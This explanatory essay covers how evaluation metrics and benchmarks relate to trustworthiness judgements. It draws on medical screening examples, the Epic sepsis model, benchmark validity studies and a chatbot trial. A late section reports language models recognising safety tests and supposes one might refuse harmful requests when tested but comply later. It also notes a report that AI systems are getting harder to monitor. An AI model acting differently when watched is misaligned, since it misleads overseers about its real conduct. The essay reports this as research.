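# How evaluation metrics for machine learning models relate to stakeholders' judgements of trustworthiness

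## What does a metric measure, and what does a stakeholder judge?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Some models, called classifiers, sort cases into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Others, called language models, produce text. Developers compare models using metrics. A metric is a rule that turns a model's behaviour on some data into a number. The best known is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers can use to compare many models.

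A model's stakeholders are the people who build, buy, use or oversee it, and those whose lives it affects. Most of them had no part in building it. They include patients, radiologists, the hospital office that buys the software, the regulator who approves it for sale, and the applicant whom a bank's model turns down. They must judge whether the model deserves their trust, and often their only evidence is a metric that somebody else chose. How much the metric helps depends on what it measures and what the stakeholder wants to know.

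### Testing on unseen cases

A model's score on the examples it learned from is a poor guide to its later performance. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that the model has already adapted to those examples. Developers therefore fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions of it, and keep a test set, called the held-out data, untouched until the end.

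What the tester would like to know is the model's average loss over everybody it will ever meet,

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

where X is a case, Y the truth about it, f(X) the model's output and L the penalty for a mismatch. Nobody can compute this, since nobody has the whole future population to hand, so the average of L over the held-out cases stands in for it. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

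A score on held-out cases estimates performance on future cases only as well as the held-out cases match the future ones. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If a developer splits the recordings at random, recordings from the same person land in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by learning patterns specific to that person. The score is then a fair estimate of performance on new recordings from the same people, but it overstates performance on new people, for whom the sample size is 30, not 600. Repeating the random split many times makes the estimate more stable but no more accurate. Similarly, a test that mixes data from several hospitals provides no evidence about performance at a hospital that contributed no data.

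Another weakness is that test data is reused. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the method rests on the hope of having a fresh sample, and that testing repeatedly on the same data appears to void the statistical guarantee. Benchmarks routinely reuse data this way because they generally keep the same split permanently.

### The four counts

A classifier that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In screening for an illness, a true positive is an ill person whom the model flags, and a true negative is a healthy person whom it clears. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is an ill person whom the model misses. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, set out the standard formulas, with TP, TN, FP and FN for the four counts:

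- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who are ill
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill people whom the model flags

Medical writers call recall sensitivity and precision positive predictive value. They also use specificity, the share of healthy people whom the model clears.

In an imaginary example, a tester runs two screening models, A and B, on the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Each model gives a fixed yes or no.

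| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 60 | 90 |
| Ill and missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives) | 40 | 150 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives) | 860 | 750 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 60% | 37.5% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of cleared people who are ill | 4.4% | 1.3% |

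A's accuracy is eight points higher than B's. But a rule that declared all 1,000 people healthy would score 90%, which is better than B, without finding anyone who is ill. Healthy people make up nine tenths of the sample, so accuracy mostly reflects how a model classifies them. The recall estimates are also less precise than the accuracy estimates, because they are based on only the 100 people who are ill rather than all 1,000. By the usual approximation, A's true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

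Metrics meant to correct for the rarity of illness can rank the same models differently. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is higher for A (0.60, against 0.53 for B), while balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is higher for B (87%, against 78% for A). Liu and colleagues recommend F1 for lopsided data like these. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their requirements, which were that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences of errors properly. Their case looks stronger for screening, because F1 leaves out true negatives, and a large part of a screening programme's value is that it rightly leaves healthy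 people alone.

### Ranking and probabilities

Many classifiers produce a probability and convert it to a yes or no with a threshold. Testers can examine the probabilities directly. The area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks people at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

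Calibration is a separate property. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20% chance of illness, about 20 in 100 turn out to be ill. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, which means it ranked them well. But its probabilities were too low, as there were 23% more cancers than they implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, even though no woman would then come near the threshold for major surgery.

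Liu and colleagues warn that AUC can be misleading when an illness is very rare, because a large number of false alarms can still be a small fraction of healthy people. Van Calster and colleagues respond to such criticism that AUC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. Both positions imply that nobody should adopt a model based on its AUC alone.

Models A and B give only fixed answers, so there are no probabilities to examine. But their counts could come from a single model, used with a strict threshold for A and a lax one for B. In that case A and B would have the same AUC, so AUC could not help anyone choose between them.

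### Which model is better, and for whom?

Model B is better for people who are ill, because it misses one in ten of them, while A misses four in ten. Healthy people do better under A, with about a 4% chance of a needless follow-up compared with 17% under B. But people don't know whether they are ill when they come to the clinic. Van Calster and colleagues make the related point that recall is calculated among people with a given outcome, which nobody knows yet, while precision is calculated among people with a given result, which is already known. A person with a positive result has a 60% chance of being ill if the result came from A, and a 37.5% chance if it came from B. A negative result is more reassuring from B. The clinic has to follow up 100 people under A and 240 under B.

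Moving from A to B finds 30 more ill people at the price of 110 more false alarms, a little under four for each extra case. If the follow-up is a blood test, few would hesitate. If it is an operation, many would. Real clinicians differ widely on rates of exchange like this one. When Van Calster and colleagues describe how doctors from several countries would use ADNEX to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, the acceptable thresholds run from 5% to 40%. The lower figure amounts to accepting up to 19 needless major operations for each cancer properly treated, and the upper figure to accepting three for every two. Carried over to the screening example, the 5% doctor would choose model B and the 40% doctor model A, without either having misread a number. (A measure called net benefit writes the rate of exchange into the score.)

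### Trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Researchers on this subject need four terms, although "trustworthy" and "trusted" mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on a system for a given purpose. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of those properties. Trust is the person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at risk. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the model's advice.

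*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) makes these distinctions, using the terms "actual" trustworthiness and "trusting behavior", and shows how the four can differ. A user may trust a system and still do the job by hand because the stakes are high. Another may follow its output under time pressure, or because colleagues do, without trusting it much. People also differ in how readily they trust anything, so two users with the same estimate of a model's trustworthiness can reach different decisions. Trust is called calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. This sense of the word is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. Schlicker and colleagues rightly object that researchers have also used "calibrated trust" to mean accurate estimates of trustworthiness and correct reliance.

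In their account, trustworthiness is relative to the person. They separate a system's characteristics, such as its accuracy on a particular data set, from whether that accuracy is high enough, which depends on the standards of the person judging it. A novice who wants to do better than unaided guessing may reasonably accept a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy, where an expert would need 95%. Even when two people hold the same standard, a system may perform well enough for only one of them. Suppose a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both want a melanoma detector to be right at least 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the person with light skin.

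Stakeholders' standards also cover more than performance. Much of this research draws on a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, in which Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Accuracy, recall and AUC are all evidence of ability. A patient who worries about what the company will do with the scans can't find out from these metrics.

Researchers often blur the distinction between trust, a psychological state, and the properties that warrant it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 papers containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that engaged substantially with the concept. Some of the 43 measured trustworthiness by precision, recall and similar metrics, while others used questionnaires or counted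 how often participants agreed with the system. Mehrotra and colleagues call this a "problematic conflation" and find that theory offers little explanation of how trust and the properties that warrant it relate. They also found that 34 of the 43 papers did not report checking whether their measurements were valid. The review covers only two conferences and one keyword, so it may not represent the wider field, but the distinction should be familiar to researchers at these conferences.

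The confusion also appears in individual questionnaire items. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a widely used trust scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, includes items on whether the system has integrity, whether respondents can trust it and whether they are familiar with it. The first item concerns perceived trustworthiness, the second concerns trust, and the third concerns neither. Suppose a hospital gave model A a more attractive screen and its doctors' scores on such a scale went up. A study that took the scale as a measure of trustworthiness would report an improvement, even though model A would still miss 40 of every 100 ill people.

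### From the metric to the judgement

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how people estimate a system's trustworthiness. It is adapted from psychological work on how people judge one another. People cannot observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Schlicker and colleagues argue that people cannot directly observe a system's trustworthiness either, or even its accuracy in the full sense, because any test covers only some of the cases. People infer these qualities from cues such as a figure in the manual, a colleague's recommendation, a company logo, the look of the interface or a crash at a bad moment.

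On this view, a metric is one cue among many. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) also separates a model's real performance from the performance metrics that approximate it and communicate it to users. According to Schlicker and colleagues, whether a person draws the right inference from a cue depends on four conditions. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it goes along with the quality in question, and it must be available. The person must detect it and use it properly, which includes giving it the right weight. Their conceptual model relies on other people's experiments for support, but it is a convenient way to examine how a metric can mislead, because a metric can fail any of the four conditions.

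Relevance fails when the test does not resemble the use, as with the brain-wave recordings. It can also fail when nothing about the model has changed. Move model A from the clinic to the general population, where suppose 1% of people are ill, and keep its recall and specificity as they were. Among 10,000 people it will flag 60 of the 100 who are ill and 440 who are healthy. Precision drops from 60% to 12%, while accuracy goes up, from 92% to 95.2%. ADNEX provides a real case of a metric moving the wrong way. Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities so that they fitted the observed frequency of cancer better, and at the 10% threshold its accuracy got markedly worse. The correction raised recall and lowered specificity, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as equal errors, although a 10% threshold presupposes that one is nine times as bad as the other.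 Relevance can also wear off with time, for instance when a virus mutates and a detector trained on the old strain falls behind, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on performance figures. (The wider problem of whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure goes by the name of construct validity.)

Availability is the easiest condition to check, and in medicine it is often not met. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed the public summaries of all 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Only 49 (29.2%) reported both sensitivity and specificity. This probably overstates the gap somewhat, since some devices, such as those that outline an organ on a scan, make no yes-or-no diagnosis. Even so, accuracy alone is a weak substitute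 for the pair. A model that is 92% accurate on 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, makes 80 errors. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 20%, if all 80 are missed cases, to 100%, if all are false alarms.

Such gaps can arise far from the people they harm. In Schlicker and colleagues' account, judgements pass along a network, from designers to certifiers to the managers who buy a system and then to its users, and each party produces new cues for the next. They describe a designer who measures accuracy, precision and recall but reports only accuracy to the certifying body. This can happen in good faith. A designer who cares about accuracy would choose model A and report 92%, and a hospital that cares about missed cases would receive a true figure selected by someone else's standard. A company could also mislead deliberately, and Liao and Sundar observe that an accuracy figure costs little to display.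 They would like the industry to favour cues that are expensive to produce, such as outside certification and audit records, because these are harder to fake, though they concede that the expense would burden small firms most.

There is less evidence about detection. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of information about training data behind a link that hardly anyone notices, and list time pressure and limited attention among the likely reasons people miss information. People also look for what they already care about, so a user who worries about privacy may read the terms of service that other users click past. A doctor who has never thought about false alarms presumably will not look up a model's precision in its manual. Schlicker and colleagues propose eye-tracking experiments to find out what people notice.

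*Knowledge and Awareness of Performance Metrics in Dental Image Analysis* (2026) surveyed dental clinicians and researchers, who recognised accuracy and specificity fairly well but AUC and specialised image measures much less well. Even familiar terms can be misunderstood. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, the report of a 2015 trial, cites earlier research in which clinicians often confused sensitivity and specificity with predictive values. They also overinterpreted positive results, especially when the disease was rarer. A doctor who mistook model B's 90% recall for the chance that a flagged patient is ill would greatly overestimate that chance, which is 37.5% in the clinic and about 5% in the population where one person in a hundred is ill.

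Liao and Sundar explain such errors by saying that people handle cues in two ways. They either work through the information carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as that a system with numbers attached must be clever. People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation for careful work use the rule of thumb. Some clinicians do the careful work. One clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said that AUC "just gives an overall picture", and that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

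## What do standard scores leave out?

A metric can mislead even a clinician who understands it, because the people who computed it were usually asking a different question. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, distinguish two purposes of evaluation. A learner-centric evaluation tests a training method and treats the trained model only as an example of what the method produces. An application-centric evaluation tries to predict what will happen when a particular model is used among particular people. They compare asking whether a model is good, without naming its use, to asking whether a glass is good. A parent choosing a glass for a toddler wants one that won't break, while someone pouring wine for their boss wants one that impresses.

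Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 used accuracy or a similar measure, 74 used F1 or another measure of overlap, 48 used precision and 44 used AUC or something like it. In 175 papers the test data came from the same source as the training data, and 142 reported no other kind of test. Only 31 checked whether differences between models were statistically significant, and only 26 gave error bars. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance. On a test of 500 cases, a model that scores 92% gets only ten more cases right than one that scores 90%. Hutchinson and colleagues also had the impression that few papers analysed the errors themselves, but they gave no count.

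Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data is mostly reasonable for comparing training methods, since it is a fair way to see whether a method generalises at all. The score is less informative for a hospital or a shop deciding whether to use the model, because its own data may differ from the test data.

### Six assumptions

Hutchinson and colleagues count six assumptions behind using a model's test-set accuracy to judge how it will behave among its users. They illustrate these assumptions with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

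| Assumption | What the tester takes for granted | A question the tester then skips |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the model's direct effects matter | Did blind people take part in the design? |
| Abstractability from context | The input, the output and the right answer cover everything relevant | Can the user ask a person when the model is unsure? |
| Input myopia | Once the model has answered, it no longer matters what the case was | Does the app misread unusual products more often, and so fail people on medical diets? |
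| Quantifiability | One number can sum up the effects on a person, and on everyone | How many points of accuracy is a user's greater independence worth? |
| Equivalent failures | All mistakes are equally bad | Is mistaking one pasta shape for another as bad as missing an allergen? |
| Test data validity | The test set resembles the place of use | Do the test photos have the lighting and framing of photos by blind people? |

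Anyone who accepted all six assumptions would treat accuracy on the test set as a measure of fitness for use. Hutchinson and colleagues don't claim that anyone goes that far, but they argue that even sophisticated evaluations tend to drop one assumption and keep the others. For instance, testing the app on blind people's own photos addresses the last assumption in the table but not the first five. Better measurement could address several of the assumptions, but no set of photos can show whether the developer paid the labellers fairly. Scoring the output also doesn't show what users do with it, which researchers have examined in a trial of medical chatbots and a study of code review.

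### Averages and unlike errors

The melanoma detector in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If 900 of 1,000 test photos show light skin, it gets 855 of those and 80 of the other 100 right, which makes 93.5% overall. A buyer who requires 90% will conclude that it passes. It would still pass, at 90.5%, if it were right only half the time on dark skin. Reporting results separately for each group would show the difference, but Hutchinson and colleagues rarely saw this in their sample. Separate results can also be imprecise. The estimate for dark skin rests on only 100 photos, so it could be off by about eight points either way. The tester also needs to know which group each case belongs to, and often nobody has recorded it.

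Averaging over tasks can hide a weakness in the same way. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, imagine a language model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy, for a mean of 0.79. When one failure undermines everything else, as a false claim does in a fluent answer, they would judge the model by its worst score. They tried both rules on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford University with 54 models and ten tasks, and no model made the top five under both.

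The two full rankings still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89, so that result is less dramatic than it sounds. The leading models' worst score also tended to be for translation, where the metric counts word sequences shared with a reference translation and even good systems score low. Ranking models by their worst score was therefore close to ranking them by their translation score. Taking either the minimum or the mean makes sense only if the scores share a scale.

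An average also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. Accuracy and F1 both stay the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped, and the usual metrics for numerical predictions ignore whether a prediction is too high or too low. A model that forecasts river levels gets the same mean absolute error for being a metre too high as for being a metre too low, although only the low forecast leaves people in a flood without warning. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend reporting the kinds of error separately or giving each its own weight. This helps, but errors of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. If a vision system misses a pedestrian on the pavement, that counts as one false negative, just as it does if the pedestrian is crossing the road, and a tester can tell the two errors apart only by going back to the images.

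### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their 2021 report, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, gives an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of patients, so about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*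 (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes the missed-case and alert rates in a collection of 28 cases where good scores accompanied disappointing results in use.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But one of the study's authors said Epic's analysis was not wrong. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a notice from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), this author explains that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well partly because this input reflects the doctor's suspicion.

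The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could therefore have come from at least two differences, the hospital and the definition of success. Later tests suggest that the hospital mattered a good deal. The meta-analysis pooled three outside studies and got 0.65, and results varied between sites far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported.

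In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had adjusted it. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

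| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The AUC still leaves out much of what ward staff need to know. The AUC was highest at MetroHealth, yet a flagged patient in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis, because sepsis was more common there. A risk score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan and nowhere else. For each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

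The table also omits some patients. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to discard predictions from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. They checked whether the model performed worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity, and found no sign that it did. They did not measure whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the model's second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

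### Construct validity

The dispute over billing codes was about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A hospital's bill for sepsis is only evidence that the patient had sepsis. In one of Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases, which had worse consequences, a system used patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care and enrolled too few Black patients. A high score for such a model could correctly reflect how well it predicts costs without showing how well it identifies need.

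The problem is harder for language models, since developers want to measure qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness that nobody can look up in a record. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. For each benchmark, they examined the quality it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring, and the claims its makers drew from the results. About 78% of the papers defined the quality, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, about the same share as Hutchinson and colleagues had found for significance tests in an earlier sample. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and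 the review left out benchmarks that companies publish on their own, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Bean and colleagues give two examples of how a benchmark's validity can fail. If a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. The second example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but question its use as evidence of logical reasoning more broadly.

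Researchers can also test validity statistically. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different qualities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed the test, and some pairs with the same label produced unrelated or opposite rankings. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, although the two groups are meant to measure different qualities. A benchmark's format, such as whether another language model grades the answers, predicted agreement better than the quality the benchmark was meant to measure.

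Their most striking example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This matters to buyers because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, and a company could improve it by making the model better at reading comprehension.

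Desai and colleagues note that low agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Safety may consist of several different properties, so two sound benchmarks could disagree. Either way, a good result on one safety benchmark gives stakeholders only weak evidence about the others. The method can also support a benchmark's design. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and benchmarks that test whether it refuses harmless ones gave strongly opposed rankings, as the makers of the second kind intended.

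### Scores that go out of date

A benchmark can lose its validity over time. Once its questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues expect this contamination even when developers act in good faith. They say that models do significantly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, which they consider a likely sign of contamination. A popular benchmark can also lose validity more slowly, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, and over the years those techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular.

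Gilda and Gilda cite an estimate that a fixed test set stays useful for six to twelve months. Like Schlicker and colleagues, they propose giving every score an expiry date, perhaps after weeks for crowd workers' ratings and after months for a controlled study with people. These periods are suggestions, and nobody has yet measured how quickly each kind of evidence goes out of date. With expiry dates, a buyer comparing an old result with a new one on the same leaderboard could at least see that the old one may no longer hold.

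Using a model can also change the data used to score it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model seem more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely.

### Models that suspect a test

Using test results to predict how a model will behave in use assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that language models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown. The company Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, by examining the model's internal workings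 during safety audits. An automated judge rated 43% of the transcripts as showing that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the score. The problem is probably worse for tests of conduct than for tests of ability, because a model that notices it is being tested could refuse a harmful request and comply later, whereas noticing the test would not be enough to let it solve a hard equation. More realistic test questions would help only if the model could no longer tell the test from real use. Monitoring the model in use might reveal a change in its behaviour, but several of the properties that allow monitors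 to catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The case for standard scores

Standard scores remain popular for good reasons. They take relatively few resources to produce. Desai and colleagues' whole exercise took about 1,050 hours of processor time, whereas Wong and colleagues needed months of patient records from four health systems. Scores also let a buyer compare dozens of models on identical questions, which no buyer could do by trying each one out. And scoring against a fixed key that accepts only the right answer gives no marks for polish. Gilda and Gilda cite research in which language models acting as judges gave higher marks to longer and more polished answers even when these contained factual errors.

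Repeatability is a more limited advantage. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, the correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks. On four others, where small differences in answer format could cause a right answer to be marked wrong, it was only 0.25. Just three models appeared in both data sets, so both figures are uncertain. Still, another team can find such discrepancies by rerunning a benchmark, but can't check a colleague's good impression of a product that way.

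Critics of standard scores also rely on them. The Michigan researchers used an ordinary AUC to show that the first Epic model performed poorly, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. They kept the standard metric but changed the data and the definition of sepsis, taking both from the setting where doctors would use the model. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the second version the same way before relying on it.

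## Do benchmark scores hold up when people use the model?

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients learns how well the model predicts, but not what its staff will do with the predictions. People have even more influence on the result with a chatbot, because they also decide what to tell it. Several research teams have compared a model's benchmark score with the results people got when they used it, or with experts' assessments of its work. Those results and assessments are usually much lower than the benchmark score.

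### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or what they already knew. Each of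 the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

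A health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to the public needs the comparison between the groups more than the models' own scores. In that comparison, these three chatbots gave people no advantage over what they would have done anyway. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite two similar results for doctors. In one study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in the other, a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

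### What users said and what they kept

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, which shows roughly where the information went missing.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
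| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

On average, the share fell from about 95% to 69% when a participant, rather than a researcher, described the case, and fell by at least as much again when the participant wrote down an answer. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models in conversation are within the margin of error, so their order there means little.

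To find out why the models did worse in conversation, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully reply. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

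The score of 94.9% therefore depends on somebody having already written a complete account of the case. In a clinic, the doctor draws out much of that account by asking questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. A chatbot can do some of this too. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google agent that leads people through a set sequence before a doctor's appointment, collecting their medical background and helping them choose questions. They compared it with a plain chatbot built on the same language model. Over 866 conversations with 802 American adults, both the participants and clinicians who did not know which version they were reading preferred the agent. A benchmark score for the underlying model could not have predicted this difference, since both versions used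 the same model. Tan and colleagues measured the quality of the conversations, but have not yet studied whether people who prepare this way do better in the appointment or afterwards. The clinicians' ratings also had no significant correlation with the participants' ratings, so neither group's ratings could replace the other's.

The Oxford participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions, which better questions would not have solved. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%. Relevant conditions appeared less often in final answers than in conversations partly because participants listed fewer conditions, which gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one. Even so, about half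 or more of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had held back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it, a sensible precaution that also left the chatbot with less information.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

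Developers would prefer a quicker, cheaper test to a trial with 1,298 people if it predicted the same result. Bean, Payne and colleagues tried two. For the first, they took 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. The researchers then compared each model's exam score for each scenario with the participants' results. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing what to do, and exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

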